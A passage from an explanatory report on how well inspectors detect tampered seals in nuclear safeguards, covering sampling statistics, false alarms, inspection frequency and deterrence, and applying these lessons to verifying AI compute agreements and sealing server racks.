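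But if someone defeated a seal successfully, there would be no report of it either. The agency might also discover a defeat without announcing it, since it often shares its findings with member states in confidential reports. The Sochi investigators had Rodchenkov, a participant who was willing to talk, as well as stored bottles to examine and unused ones for comparison. Without him, they might never have thought to examine the caps under a microscope.

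The lack of publicly known cases may be only weak evidence that none have occurred, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose states have defeated IAEA seals on ten unrelated occasions, and each case had a 50% chance of becoming public. The chance that none became public would be about 0.1%. If each case had only a 10% chance of becoming public, that figure would be about 35%.

But covert defeats by one state would probably be related. The same team might use the same method repeatedly, as the FSB did, and one defector could expose all of them. If all ten defeats belonged to a single program with a 10% chance of exposure, there would be a 90% chance that nobody outside the program had heard of any of them.

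## How well do inspectors notice tampering, and what helps them?

An inspector has to check that a container has the right seal and judge whether anyone has opened the seal. Experiments suggest that people are good at matching seal numbers to a list but much worse at recognizing careful tampering. Hardly any of the published experiments used real treaty seals, so most of the evidence is indirect.

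Working conditions make both jobs harder. IAEA inspectors often work with little time in loud, hot or cramped places, and they may wear protective gear that makes it awkward to use tools or write notes. They may also be jet-lagged and share no language with the facility's staff.

### Matching seals to a list

Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues at Sandia first studied how well people check seal records. In *Cognitive Science Evaluation of Safeguards Inspector List Comparison Activities*, they had laboratory employees compare two on-screen lists of 36 seal numbers, each paired with a container number. One list represented the inspector's records and the other the facility's. Some seals were missing from the facility's list, some were paired with the wrong container, and some had two neighboring digits swapped. Participants also had to report any change in the screen's background color, which stood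 in for noticing something odd in the room.

In *Human Performance Testing for Cognitive Science-Informed Information Provision*, Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues analyzed results from 15 participants, who were fastest when both lists were in the same order. Overall accuracy was close to perfect in every format, but participants missed more of the swapped digits when the order matched. The team suggests that people who expect the next number to match are less likely to notice a subtle difference. Participants noticed only 40 to 60% of the color changes. About half the participants caught most of the changes, while the other half caught few or none.

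The team then ran three experiments that were closer to a routine inspection, in which inspectors check only a sample of the seals. Each participant had a list of 18 seals to check against 36 in the "facility".

| Task | People analyzed | Seals sorted correctly, depending on format | What made people faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare a short list with a longer one | 15 | 95–97% | Lists in the same order, or color coding |
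| View sealed containers one at a time | 12 | 93–97% | A list in the facility's order or in numerical order |
| Move between four virtual rooms | 16 | 94–96% | A list in the facility's order, and a map that marked finished seals |

The format had no significant effect on accuracy in any of the three, but it had a large effect on speed. When people viewed containers one at a time, they took an average of 16.7 seconds per seal with a list in the facility's order and 21.9 seconds with a list in random order. Color coding had helped a lot with two lists side by side, but it no longer helped here, and two people complained that it was distracting.

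In the virtual rooms, people hardly looked at the room numbers on their lists, perhaps because some of the numbers were deliberately wrong. They did use the map that grayed out finished seals, since without it several went back and rechecked every seal in a room. The fastest combination saved 5 to 10 seconds per seal, which would save an inspector 17 to 33 minutes over 200 seals.

Someone who gets 96% of seals right has only about a 48% chance of finishing a list of 18 without a mistake, if mistakes are independent. However, the researchers deliberately made the lists tricky, and a second look would probably clear up many of the errors.

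The participants were Sandia employees at computers, and the "seal" in the later experiments was a yellow circle on a green square. The results probably still carry over quite well to reading seal numbers in a real facility, because the mental task is much the same. They don't show whether an inspector would recognize a counterfeit, because a competent forger copies the right number and the forged seal will match the list.

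The missed color changes suggest that an inspector absorbed in a list could also walk past a freshly repaired panel. The team found a similar problem when it took 60 employees on an escorted tour of a two-story industrial building. Those who carried a map were better afterwards at pointing towards landmarks, but slower to recognize objects along the route that nobody had told them to remember. Gastelum and colleagues suspect that they had been looking at the map instead of the building. A tablet that guides an inspector to the next seal could have the same drawback.

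### Recognizing a seal that somebody has opened

The best-known test of tamper detection took place at a security seals symposium in Santa Barbara, California, in 2006. A student on Johnston's team had opened some food and drug packages using simple methods, and 71 experts in tamper detection (Johnston gives 72) tried to tell which ones. According to Johnston and Warner, the experts' results were "statistically the same as random guessing".

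The group was large enough that bad luck is unlikely to explain its poor results. If each expert judged only one package and the student had opened half of them, a group that was right two-thirds of the time would still have had about a three-in-four chance of doing clearly better than guessing.

The test shows that general expertise in tampering may help very little when people have to rely on their eyes alone, even when they know that somebody has tampered with some of the items. But it doesn't show that the IAEA's examiners are guessing too, because packaging for food and medicine has no hidden marks like those inside a metal cup seal, and nobody photographs it on the day it is closed. The packaging is also cheap, and Johnston thinks that manufacturers often design it more to limit their legal liability than to detect tampering.

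Johnston's team got a somewhat better result with imitations of ancient clay seals. Volunteers saw a genuine impression, which they could keep in some of the trials, and then tried to pick out counterfeits made with materials available thousands of years ago. They were wrong nearly a third of the time. They called far too many impressions fake, even though the team had told them that counterfeits were a small minority.

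Mistaking genuine seals for counterfeits would be a serious problem for an inspection agency. Suppose 5 seals in a batch of 100 are counterfeit, and an inspector misjudges a third of the counterfeits and a third of the genuine seals. The inspector will flag about 35 seals, of which only about three are counterfeit. A host could reasonably refuse to open 35 containers on that evidence.

Much more research exists on factory inspection, where people look for flaws in manufactured parts. *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century* (See, Drury and colleagues) gives a minimum error rate of about one in a thousand for very simple accept-or-reject tasks. Most inspection is more complicated, with error rates typically of 20 to 30%, a figure that goes back to a 1975 publication by Drury and Fox. Inspectors miss real flaws much more often than they report imaginary ones. *Visual Inspection Reliability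 Study* (See, 2014) adds that no flaw is detected by every inspector and that detection varies over time.

Sandia also tested people who inspect precision parts for US nuclear weapons. See's *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts* reports that 82 inspectors examined 140 parts for eight kinds of defect and correctly rejected 85% of the defective ones. Preliminary results from the same research suggested that accuracy ranged from about 10% to 90% depending on the type of defect.

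For seals, that range matters more than the average because tampering, unlike a factory defect, is deliberate. A host chooses how to attack a seal and can practise until it finds the kind of damage that inspectors are worst at noticing. Factory inspectors also see real defects fairly often, whereas a seal inspector could work a whole career without knowingly seeing a skilfully defeated seal.

Seal examiners have some advantages over the weapons inspectors, who spent about a minute on each part. The IAEA's staff in Vienna may have about 15 minutes for a metal cup seal and can take it apart. It therefore seems reasonable to guess that inspectors would miss ordinary damage 20 to 30% of the time, but they would probably miss a repair by a state's specialists more often.

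Changing how inspectors work looks more promising than trying to select better ones. Another Sandia team collected data from more than 1,000 airport security officers and tried many ways of predicting who would be good at finding threats in X-ray images, including tests of eyesight, intelligence and spatial reasoning. No test or group of tests explained more than 4% of the variation in accuracy.

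### Training with tampered seals

Johnston and Warner, in *Security Theater in Future Arms Control Regimes*, write that the people who install and inspect seals "almost always" lack the specific training and hands-on experience they need. They argue that inspectors should know how an attacker would most likely defeat the particular seal they are checking, and look for signs of that attack. Johnston and colleagues say that learning this takes substantial training, many samples of attacked seals and a lot of practice.

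In a visual inspection, people mainly look for suspicious features and decide whether they matter, and they are more likely to fail at finding them. Someone who has handled twenty repaired seals knows where repairs tend to show. The counterfeit clay seals, for example, were on average 7.5 to 9.5% smaller than the genuine impressions because the castings used to make them shrank as they dried. A volunteer who knew this and had a genuine impression to measure against could have reliably identified the counterfeits, but the team hadn't told anyone what to look for.

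Some evidence from other fields suggests that training works. In simulated aircraft inspections, novices became better at finding defects after watching where experts looked. But training has limits. The weapons inspectors were supposed to have at least a year's experience and to be trained to 90% accuracy before the test, yet they still accepted 15% of the defective parts. No published trial seems to compare trained and untrained inspectors on treaty seals, although one would be fairly cheap to run.

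A collection of tampered seals is also sensitive, since someone who studies it may learn which attacks leave the faintest traces. The IAEA recruits inspectors from many countries, including ones that it inspects. The agency could reduce the risk by showing trainees what the damage looks like without explaining how the testers caused it. The collection also needs regular additions, because every new seal design needs its own samples and inspectors who have practised only on old attacks may miss a new one.

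### Comparing a seal with its own photograph

A photograph of the installed seal, taken at installation, is a better guide than another genuine seal of the same type because it shows the installed seal's own scratches and how its wire sits. The inspector can then look for differences between two images instead of judging whether a scratch looks suspicious.

Memory is a poor way to detect changes in a seal. Many of Sandia's participants failed to notice that the entire background of a screen had changed color within the last few minutes, even though they knew it might. It is unreasonable to expect an inspector to remember a small mark on one of several hundred seals after a year.

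People can miss differences between photographs too, particularly if the camera angle or lighting has changed. A blink comparator can help by switching rapidly between two aligned images, so that anything that has moved seems to jump. Johnston and Warner mention this technique for one of their prototypes, a box of beads whose arrangement changes if somebody disturbs it. The reader for the IAEA's new passive seal has its own lens and light, which should also make pictures easier to compare.

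Photographs probably have the clearest mechanism of all the improvements, but they can't show damage outside the frame or a defect that was already there at installation. Ordinary wear also changes how a seal looks, so an inspector needs to know what a year of dust and vibration does to an untouched one. Otherwise, any comparison could lead to a dispute with the host.

### Test seals and random laboratory checks

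Real tampering is so rare that inspectors come to expect an intact seal, and the swapped digits in the Sandia experiment suggest that this expectation makes people less observant. An agency could counter it by adding defeated seals to routine work without telling the examiners. The examiners would then have a reason to look carefully at every seal, and could learn from the ones they missed. See and colleagues list feedback and the frequency of defects among the factors that affect inspectors' performance.

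Test seals would also let the agency measure how likely its examiners are to catch a tampered seal. If they caught all of 59 test seals, the agency could be 95% confident that they would miss fewer than one in 20 seals of the same kind. Catching 59 clumsy repairs would be little evidence that they could catch a skilful one, so the people who prepare the test seals should be as skilled as the agency can find.

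Testing inspectors with deliberately defeated seals would be easy to arrange for metal cup seals, because a colleague in Vienna could add a few to a returned batch. It would be much harder at a nuclear facility. The agency would probably need the host's help to plant the seals, and the host would then learn which kinds of tampering the inspectors miss. A mock facility avoids this problem, but inspectors who know they are in one will be unusually alert. There doesn't seem to be any published record of the IAEA testing its examiners this way.

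Inspectors could also send a random share of seals to a laboratory, even when those seals pass in the field. This would restore some of the protection that the agency loses when field checks replace the internal examination in Vienna. Inspectors should choose the seals on the day of the visit, without advice from the host, so that nobody can prepare particular ones for the laboratory.

Sending a small sample of seals to a laboratory adds only a little protection for any single container. Suppose a field check catches half of all defeated seals and a laboratory catches 90% of those that the field check missed. If inspectors send 10% of the seals that pass to the laboratory, the chance of detecting one defeated seal rises from 50% to 54.5%. The sample is much more useful against a host that has used the same method on many seals, since one discovery would give the agency reason to reexamine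 the rest. Over several years, the laboratory results would also show how often field checks miss a defeated seal.

The microscope work on the Sochi bottles is only weak support for random checks, because the investigators already knew which bottles to suspect.

### Spare seals, used parts and a second inspector

A genuine blank seal is a better starting point for a counterfeit than anything a workshop could make from scratch, and parts from used seals are almost as good. The agency should therefore count its unused seals, keep them locked up, and recover every piece of any seal its inspectors remove. Travel is a weak point because inspectors may well keep the seals in their luggage overnight at a hotel in the host country.

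Secure storage also prevents people from weakening a seal before its first use. The installation photograph wouldn't expose this, since it would show the altered seal as the correct one. If staff pick each seal at random from a large stock, a person who has altered one can't control where it will go. These precautions are cheap and sensible, but apparently nobody has published figures on how many seals attackers have obtained or altered this way.

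Working in pairs might help because different inspectors notice different flaws. If each inspector misses 25% of defeated seals and their mistakes are unrelated, the pair will miss only about 6%. But their mistakes are probably related, because some repairs are invisible to everyone. If 20% of defeats are impossible to see and each inspector misses about 6% of the rest, one inspector will still miss about 25% overall, and a pair will miss about 20%.

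The pair will do worse than that if the second inspector just agrees with the first, so each should write down a verdict before they talk. A partner also makes it harder for one inspector to take a bribe or skip a difficult seal. Johnston and Warner consider a two-person rule prudent, but they say most organizations define it vaguely and apply it inconsistently. They found almost no research on it apart from work on missile silos.

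Small changes to routine may help as much as extra staff. The good practices See lists from a US weapons plant include searching for one type of defect at a time and taking breaks before attention fades. Experts recommend inspecting for no more than two hours continuously. Inspectors miss defects when they have too little time per item, but they start to report defects that aren't there when they have too much.

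### Can a machine do the looking?

Machines are well suited to reading a number and finding it on a list because they don't get tired or jet-lagged. Sandia has been developing a robotic assistant called Inspecta to help safeguards inspectors with routine tasks like this. The list experiments suggest that such an assistant could save a lot of time but improve accuracy only a little, since people already sorted at least 93% of the seals correctly. The larger benefit may be that an inspector who doesn't have to read out numbers can pay attention to the seals and the room.

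The closest recent work to judging whether somebody has opened a seal concerns manufacturing. Sandia National Laboratories' *AI's eyes to help with component inspections* describes a project on ceramic weapon parts, which technicians currently check for tiny flaws with a microscope and a small wand of light. In the project, imaging systems make a detailed digital record of each ceramic block before it becomes a finished part, and AI helps people inspect it. This resembles a seal examiner's work, except that nobody has tried to hide the flaws.

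Software that learns from examples may work poorly on treaty seals, because an agency might have thousands of images of untouched seals and almost none of seals that a state has defeated. Software that compares two photographs of the same seal doesn't need such examples. It can mark every difference and let a person decide which ones suggest tampering. Image recognition is now good enough that this should work well for visible changes, but there seem to be no published results from 2025 or 2026 on how well machine vision detects skilled tampering with treaty seals.

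Older research favored combining people and machines. A 1983 study of jet engine bearings found that neither unaided people nor full automation inspected them effectively, and researchers reported ten years later that a mixture usually did better than either. The findings on full automation are too old to apply to today's systems, but the problems with human inspection have probably changed less. See and colleagues warn that automation can turn an active inspector into a passive supervisor whose attention drifts. Inspectors already trust electronic readers too much, and a simple precaution would be to have them record their own verdict before seeing the machine's.

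### When the operator attaches or removes the seal

Letting the facility's staff attach and remove seals saves trips, but Johnston and colleagues warn that this is a serious weakness with conventional seals, even if an inspector is watching. Staff could leave a seal not quite closed, or secretly substitute another one when attaching or removing it.

If the operator attaches a seal with no inspector present, the agency also needs to know what was in the container at that moment, because a good seal is worthless if staff emptied the container beforehand. Cameras or other instruments have to cover the whole period from the last measurement to the closing of the seal. Inspectors can't fill a gap in that coverage by checking the seal on their next visit.

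Removal creates a different problem because it leaves the physical evidence with the suspected cheater. If the operator cuts a metal cup seal on Monday and the inspector collects the pieces on Friday, the operator has four days to alter or replace them. An active seal is better suited to removal by the operator because it keeps an authenticated log, but the IAEA requires an inspector to verify the seal before anyone detaches it, which reduces the savings.

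Johnston and colleagues suggest several procedures for these situations. In "choose or keep", as the name suggests, inspectors would pick which seals to use and keep others to examine, so a host that altered some of them would risk exposure. Inspectors can also keep the used parts or hold unpredictable challenge inspections. These ideas are sensible, but little public evidence shows how well they work against a determined host.

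Operators could reasonably handle active seals on routine shipments, where cameras cover the work and inspectors arrive unpredictably. For a passive seal on a container that will stay closed for ten years, the agency needs only one trip to attach it properly, and skipping that trip isn't worth the risk.

### Checking the inspectors

A dishonest inspector can undo all of these measures by reporting that a broken seal was intact. In 2005 Johnston and colleagues criticized the IAEA for doing little or no background checking on its employees before or after hiring them. They worried about the staff who process and interpret inspection data as well as those who visit facilities. The agency may have changed its practice since then.

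They list several arguments against background checks and reject all of them. One is that the host escorts inspectors inside a facility. Escorts protect the host from inspectors, but they don't protect the agency from an inspector who is working for the host. Other objections are stronger. Attitudes to privacy differ between countries, European rules may discourage such checks, and judging people's loyalty is very imprecise. An international agency would also have to get much of its information from the inspector's own government, which might have recruited the inspector as a spy.

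Johnston and colleagues admit that screening often works badly. They call the polygraph tests used by some US agencies highly dubious, and think that treating employees well is probably the most powerful protection, because disgruntled staff are more likely to steal or spy. But good treatment won't stop an inspector whose government ordered the deception. To guard against such an inspector, an agency needs measures that don't depend on trusting any one person, such as sending inspectors in changing pairs and having a different office examine the random laboratory sample.

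Lazy inspectors may be a more common problem than disloyal ones. Johnston says many programs have a real problem with inspectors who claim to have checked seals they never looked at. A reported serial number doesn't prove that anyone visited, since an inspector could copy it from last year's report. A new photograph from the agency's reader is much better evidence, and so is the code from an anti-evidence seal.

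## How many seals must be checked, and how often?

Inspectors at a large site rarely have time to examine every seal, so they check a random sample. The chance that the sample exposes a cheater depends on four numbers:

- **N**, the number of seals at the site
- **d**, the number of those that the host has defeated
- **n**, the number that the inspector examines
- **p**, the per-seal detection probability, which is the chance that an inspector who examines a defeated seal recognizes it as defeated

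For any one defeated seal, the inspector has a chance of n/N of examining it and then a chance of p of recognizing it. The chance of catching the host through that seal is therefore pn/N, and the chance of missing it is 1 − pn/N. To get away with it, the host needs the inspector to miss all d of them. If the misses are unrelated, their probabilities multiply:

Chance of missing every defeated seal ≈ (1 − pn/N)^d

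Suppose inspectors have sealed 1,000 servers with eight accelerators each, and the host wants to remove 400 accelerators, which means opening 50 servers. An inspector then examines 60 seals chosen at random. If the inspector recognizes every defeated seal in that sample, the formula gives 0.94^50, or a 4.5% chance of missing all 50. The exact figure is 4.2%, because the inspector doesn't pick the same seal twice. Checking 6% of the seals therefore gives about a 96% chance of finding at least one defeated seal.

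That result depends heavily on p, the share of defeated seals that inspectors recognize when they examine them. If p is only 30%, the chance of exposing the host falls to about 60%. That is a reasonable guess for p when a seal has been skillfully repaired, given how often people miss ordinary flaws. Inspectors would have to check 194 seals to bring the chance back to 95%, which at 15 minutes per seal would increase their work from 15 hours to more than 48.

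| Seals defeated | 60 checked, p = 1 | 60 checked, p = 0.3 | All 1,000 checked, p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 2% | 30% |
| 5 | 27% | 9% | 83% |
| 10 | 46% | 17% | 97% |
| 50 | 96% | 60% | Over 99.9% |

Sampling is likely to catch a host that has to open many containers, but it can easily miss one that needs to open only a few. All these figures assume that the host can't predict which seals will be checked. If the inspector always checks every fifth seal, starting from the same door, the host can defeat the rest without being caught.

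### Working back from the smallest violation that matters

An inspector doesn't know d in advance. The IAEA therefore works out how many items a state would have to tamper with to obtain a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which it might make one bomb. For plutonium, a significant quantity is 8 kg. If each container holds half a kilogram, the state would have to empty 16 containers.

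The agency then chooses β, the largest chance it will accept of missing all of them, and solves for the sample size: n = N(1 − β^(1/d)), rounded up. This is the formula above with p set to 1. It is an approximation, but Krieger and Burr show in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation for Attribute Testing* that the exact calculation saves at most three samples in any case relevant to safeguards.

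The IAEA commonly uses target detection probabilities of 20%, 50% and 90%. If 16 of 1,000 containers have been emptied, these targets require samples of 14, 43 and 135. But according to the agency's glossary, calculations for yes-or-no tests, such as checking a seal, often assume that the inspector makes no mistakes, and the probability achieved may be lower than the target. If p, the chance that a check catches a tampered seal, is 0.3, the sample of 135 gives a detection probability of about 48% instead of 90%. An inspector who knows p can correct for this by dividing the sample size by p, as long as the result doesn't exceed the number of seals.

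An agreement on AI computing would need its own version of the 8 kg threshold. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the United States, Cankaya asks readers how much covert computing would be consequential. Until negotiators settle on a figure, nobody can say whether checking 60 seals is enough. A limit that a host could break with 400 extra accelerators needs far more checking than one that would take 40,000 to break.

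### When more checking stops helping

In the formula, p and n appear only as a product, so doubling p has the same effect as doubling n. An agency with a fixed number of hours should therefore spend longer on each seal whenever the extra time raises p by a larger factor than it reduces n. For example, if spending 30 minutes on each seal instead of 15 raised p from 0.3 to 0.7, inspectors would do better to check half as many seals.

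Sample size hardly matters when p, the probability that inspectors recognize a defeated seal they examine, is close to zero. If p is one in a thousand and 50 of 1,000 seals are defeated, examining all 1,000 gives about a 5% chance of catching the host. If p is zero, the chance is zero no matter how many seals inspectors examine or how often.

The multiplication also relies on a doubtful assumption, that each defeated seal gives the inspector a fresh chance. This would be roughly true if the host's technicians were sometimes careless, so that 30% of their repairs showed. But p could average 0.3 for a different reason. There might be a 30% chance that the host's method leaves a mark that inspectors always recognize, and a 70% chance that it leaves nothing they can see. The host uses the same method on all 50 seals, so either every repair is visible or none is:

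| Seals checked | Each repair has its own 30% chance of showing | 30% chance that all repairs show |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60% | 29% |
| 194 | 95% | 30% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 30% |

The right-hand column is probably more accurate when the host is a state. Cankaya expects the host to use only attacks that have proved reliable, because it can practise on copies. Such a host has already discarded the clumsy methods that would have given the inspector those fresh chances. Checking more seals can't fix this, but a different kind of examination might, because it gives the inspector another chance to find a mark that the usual one misses.

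### What is one alarm worth?

More checking also produces more false alarms. If 1% of untouched seals look tampered with, an inspector who checks 60 at an honest site will find 0.6 false alarms on average, and has a 45% chance of finding at least one. Checking 194 seals raises the average to 1.9 and the chance to 86%. With the larger sample needed to make up for a low p, inspectors would therefore at least question, and perhaps accuse, an innocent host on most visits.

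The IAEA generally sets the false alarm probability for its statistical tests on nuclear material at a small value, such as 1%, by adjusting how large a discrepancy must be to trigger an alarm. Nobody can set the false alarm rate for seals so directly, because it depends on dust, vibration and passing forklifts as well as on the inspector's judgment.

Under Bayes' rule, the odds of cheating after an inspection equal the prior odds multiplied by how much likelier the result is if the host has cheated than if it hasn't. If the inspector starts with a 10% estimate that the host has defeated 50 of the 1,000 seals, the prior odds are 1 to 9. With p at 0.3, the average seal at a cheating site has about a 2.5% chance of raising an alarm, compared with 1% at an honest one. The chance of exactly one alarm in 60 checks is then 34% if the host has cheated and 33% if it hasn't, so that result raises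 the inspector's estimate only from 10% to 10.2%.

The alarm is evidence of tampering, but the other 59 seals looked fine, which is evidence of almost exactly the same weight against it.

| Alarms among 60 seals | Chance of cheating if 1% of untouched seals give false alarms | Chance of cheating if 0.1% do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 4% |
| 1 | 10% | 42% |
| 2 | 22% | 92% |
| 3 | 41% | Over 99% |

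Reducing false alarms is therefore very useful, even if inspectors catch no more defeated seals than before. It makes an alarm much stronger evidence of tampering, though it barely changes how much a clean inspection should reassure an inspector. The table again treats the seals as independent, but a leaking pipe could spoil three adjacent seals at a site where no one has tampered with anything. Three alarms in the same corner should worry an inspector less than three scattered ones.

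A single alarm is still useful for deciding which container to open. In the 1% case, there is about a 6% chance that the host opened the flagged container, compared with 0.5% for a container picked at random before the visit. Similarly, the IAEA does not treat an anomaly as proof that anyone has removed material, and its inspectors ultimately resolve it by verifying the material itself.

A host that cheats may try to pass off the resulting anomaly as a malfunction. Cankaya warns that deterrence weakens if the host knows this can work, but that an agreement will quickly collapse if inspectors treat every technical fault as a deliberate violation. The draft proposes testing the system beforehand to learn its usual false alarms, and agreeing on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations that ends in a finding of error or malice. The testing is fairly easy to arrange for seals, but it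 would be harder to get a host to accept in advance that an inquiry may end in a finding of malice.

### Monthly or yearly visits

In the Los Alamos tests, the median time for the fastest attack on a seal was 43 seconds. A month is about 60,000 times as long, so replacing yearly visits with monthly ones does almost nothing to prevent an attack. Fifty such attacks would take 36 minutes, plus the time needed to remove the accelerators.

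Shorter intervals between inspections limit how long the host can benefit before it risks discovery. A host that takes 400 accelerators the day after a visit can use them for 146,000 accelerator-days before the next yearly inspection, but for only 12,000 before the next monthly one. If each visit has an independent 60% chance of catching the host, it goes undetected for an average of 20 months under yearly visits and less than two months under monthly ones. The chances may not be independent, though, because a repair that inspectors could not see at one visit will probably be just as hard to see at the next.

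Frequent visits also give a host less time to prepare an attack on a seal, if inspectors replace the seals each time. If copying a seal's unique identifier takes six weeks, the host can finish the copy when seals are replaced yearly but not when they are replaced monthly.

Checking 60 seals a month at one site is expensive because it means 720 checks a year. The IAEA has about 275 inspectors regularly in the field and verified roughly 100 seals for each of them in 2021, so that one site would take up seven inspectors' average share. A cheaper option is to spread the original 60 checks over the year, at five a month, though the agency would still have to pay for eleven more trips than if it made all 60 checks at once. The chance of catching the host by the end of the year stays at about 59%, but the agency might catch it as early as the first month instead of the twelfth.

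The IAEA bases how quickly it needs to detect a diversion on how long a state would need to turn the material into metal parts for a bomb. It estimates 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is already metal, one to three months for the same materials in used reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. Inspectors of AI computing could similarly estimate how long a forbidden training run would take on the accelerators a host might plausibly divert. If the run would take three months, inspectors who visited once a year might not discover it until it was over.

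Inspections on a fixed schedule lose part of their benefit because the host knows exactly how long it has between visits. If a job needs ten days with the servers open and inspectors come on the first of every month, the host can start on the second and be certain to finish undisturbed. If inspectors instead come on random days, with a one-in-30 chance each day, they make about the same number of visits but have a 29% chance of arriving while the job is running.

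Surprise inspections have legal and practical limits, however. Under the usual nuclear agreements, the IAEA must give the host at least 24 hours' notice of a routine inspection involving plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week's notice otherwise, although it may make some routine inspections unannounced. The agreements also require the agency to keep inspections to the minimum needed for effective safeguards. The IAEA notes that short-notice inspections are difficult when the journey from the border takes longer than the notice period.

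### When an intact seal replaces a measurement

Inspectors accept these complications because they can check a seal instead of measuring the contents again, as long as they have continuity of knowledge. For the IAEA, this reduces the need to remeasure but doesn't always eliminate it.

How much assurance inspectors lose by checking seals instead of remeasuring containers depends on p, the chance that they recognize a defeated seal. In the earlier example, the host has emptied 16 of 1,000 containers of plutonium. Without seals, inspectors would have to remeasure 135 containers to have a 90% chance of finding an empty one. Suppose they instead check the seals on 135 containers and remeasure a separate random sample of 14, which saves 121 measurements. If they recognize 90% of defeated seals, their combined chance of detection is still 90%. If they recognize only 30%, it drops to about 59%. An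 agency that assumes seal checks are perfect would see the same savings in both cases and wouldn't notice the lost assurance.

Remeasurement therefore also tests the seals. Each time inspectors open a container whose seal looked intact and find everything in place, they gain a little evidence that intact seals can be trusted at that site. If they found even one container empty under a seal that looked intact, they would learn that p is lower than they thought and that they should stop relying on seals of that design elsewhere.

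Accelerators are much easier to count than plutonium is to measure, so inspectors of a data center could do more recounts. They would need to, because technicians open racks for repairs, and an inspector can't rely on a seal if the rack was opened while nobody watched.

### Why the IAEA sometimes wants two measures

Once used fuel is in a storage cask or an underground repository, it is almost impossible to measure again because nobody wants to take it out. Inspectors therefore try to make every measurement they need beforehand and then rely on stricter monitoring. The IAEA recommends dual containment and surveillance for material like this, which means at least two devices must cover every plausible route by which a host could remove material. The devices must work independently, and no single act of tampering or type of failure may affect both.

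A second seal of the same design would not qualify, because a host that can defeat one can defeat the other. Designers normally meet the requirement with devices that work on different physical principles, such as a seal and a camera. When the IAEA duplicates a device only in case one breaks down, it calls the arrangement a "single system with backup."

If a seal check misses 70% of intrusions and a camera misses half, the two together miss 35%, provided their failures are unrelated. Two identical seals would still miss 70% if the host's method leaves no visible mark. Using two different devices therefore addresses correlated misses better than checking a larger sample of seals. But different devices can still fail together if they depend on the same thing. For example, if both run on the host's electricity and neither has a battery, switching off the power disables both.

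The second device may also reduce how much the agency has to remeasure when one device fails, because the other has kept working. Remeasuring less is sensible when a camera's lamp burns out, but it could tempt a host to disable the camera, blame the wiring, and then have only the seal to defeat. An agency could discourage this by remeasuring a few containers at random after every failure, even when the working device shows no sign of tampering.

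### Would the odds deter a cheater?

Inspectors don't need to catch every violation if the risk is enough to put the host off. Aumann and Lindell (2010), in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, study parties who are willing to cheat but don't want anyone to catch them at it. They wrote about cryptographic protocols, but they think the description also fits many commercial and diplomatic settings. Their protocols allow some cheating to succeed and guarantee only that honest parties will detect any attempt with at least a chosen probability. Cankaya applies the idea to AI agreements and states the condition for deterrence:

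Probability of detection × cost of getting caught > expected gain from cheating

To deter cheating, the loss from getting caught must be more than 1.7 times the gain if the chance of detection is 60%. If the chance is 29%, as it is for 60 checks when either all repairs are detectable or none are, the loss must be about 3.5 times the gain. Nobody can measure these gains and losses for a real state, and the IAEA calls the deterrent effect of its safeguards "essentially non-quantifiable". The condition is more useful for showing which changes would strengthen deterrence.

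One such change is to stop a cheater from keeping what it gained. Aumann and Lindell compare this with robbery, in which the threat of arrest deters robbers less if they can keep the money when caught. If the host loses the whole gain on detection, the penalty has to be only two-thirds of the gain when the chance of detection is 60%. Inspectors can get the accelerators back, but they can't undo a finished training run, so early detection deters more than late detection even when the overall chance of detection is the same. This is probably the best argument for monthly visits.

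*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) argues that weak verification makes cheating less likely to be detected and also gives states a reason to break an agreement before others do. Baker found no known major failures in the strongest nuclear verification systems, which detected the few serious violations known to have been attempted under them. That record is encouraging, but it covers whole systems, which use satellites, spies and on-site measurements as well as seals, and it can't include violations that remain secret.

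Deterrence depends on how likely the host thinks it is to be caught. A host that has rehearsed its method on a hundred copies of the seal may know that the usual inspection won't reveal it. It then puts its risk near zero, whatever average the inspectors have calculated, and a larger penalty makes little difference. Cankaya replies that a cheater who wants to stay hidden has to get past every layer of defense at once, on every attempt. For seals, this argument holds only if the layers include some that the host can't rehearse against, such as a surprise recount of the accelerators or a laboratory examination of seals that inspectors choose on the day.

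## Can a working server rack be sealed?

An inspector could run a loop seal through the handle of a server rack in a minute or two, but an intact seal there would establish very little. For the inspector's count to stay valid until the next visit, the seal would have to show that:

- nobody has removed, added or swapped an accelerator
- nobody has rerouted a cable
- nobody has altered a device that the inspectors use to monitor the rack

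The host could move a working accelerator to an undeclared site and leave a dead one in its slot, and an inspector who only counts slots would not notice. Cables help determine how many accelerators can work together on one training run. A monitoring device might measure power or record network traffic, and a host that controls it can misreport what the rack is doing without touching an accelerator. Even a perfect seal would not protect the software, which the host can change over the network.

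The host has less reason to object to seals than to most kinds of inspection, because a seal records whether somebody opened the rack and reveals nothing about the models running inside. Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report led from the University of Oxford, that most ways of making hardware tamper-evident don't affect the host's own security.

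### A container full of holes

Inspectors can seal the lid of a cask of used nuclear fuel and leave it alone for years, because the cask needs no electricity and its owner rarely has a reason to open it. A working rack is much less convenient to seal. *Part II* of a series of reports on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees" (flexHEG) describes Nvidia's NVL72, a rack with 72 accelerators, held four to a tray, and nine switches that connect them (Petrie and Aarne, 2025). Accelerators of this generation give off up to 1,200 watts of heat each, so the rack must shed up to about 86 kilowatts, roughly the output of 40 electric kettles.

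In the NVL72, liquid carries most of this heat away through pipes that cross the rack's boundary. Most existing data centers use fans, which need openings for air. Power cables also enter the rack, and optical cables connect its 72 network controllers to other racks. More cables lead to storage, the internet and a separate network that staff use to manage the machines.

An inspector therefore can't treat a hole in the rack as a sign of tampering. The inspector has to compare every opening with the ones recorded at sealing, and judge whether somebody could reach an accelerator or pass an extra cable through it.

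### How often would somebody open the rack?

Repairs are a bigger problem than holes because the host's technicians have to open the rack to make them. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists everything that unexpectedly interrupted the training of a large model on 16,384 GPUs over 54 days. Faulty GPUs caused 148 interruptions and GPU memory caused another 72. (The percentage printed beside the 148 implies a lower number, but the counts add up to the stated total of 419 only with 148.)

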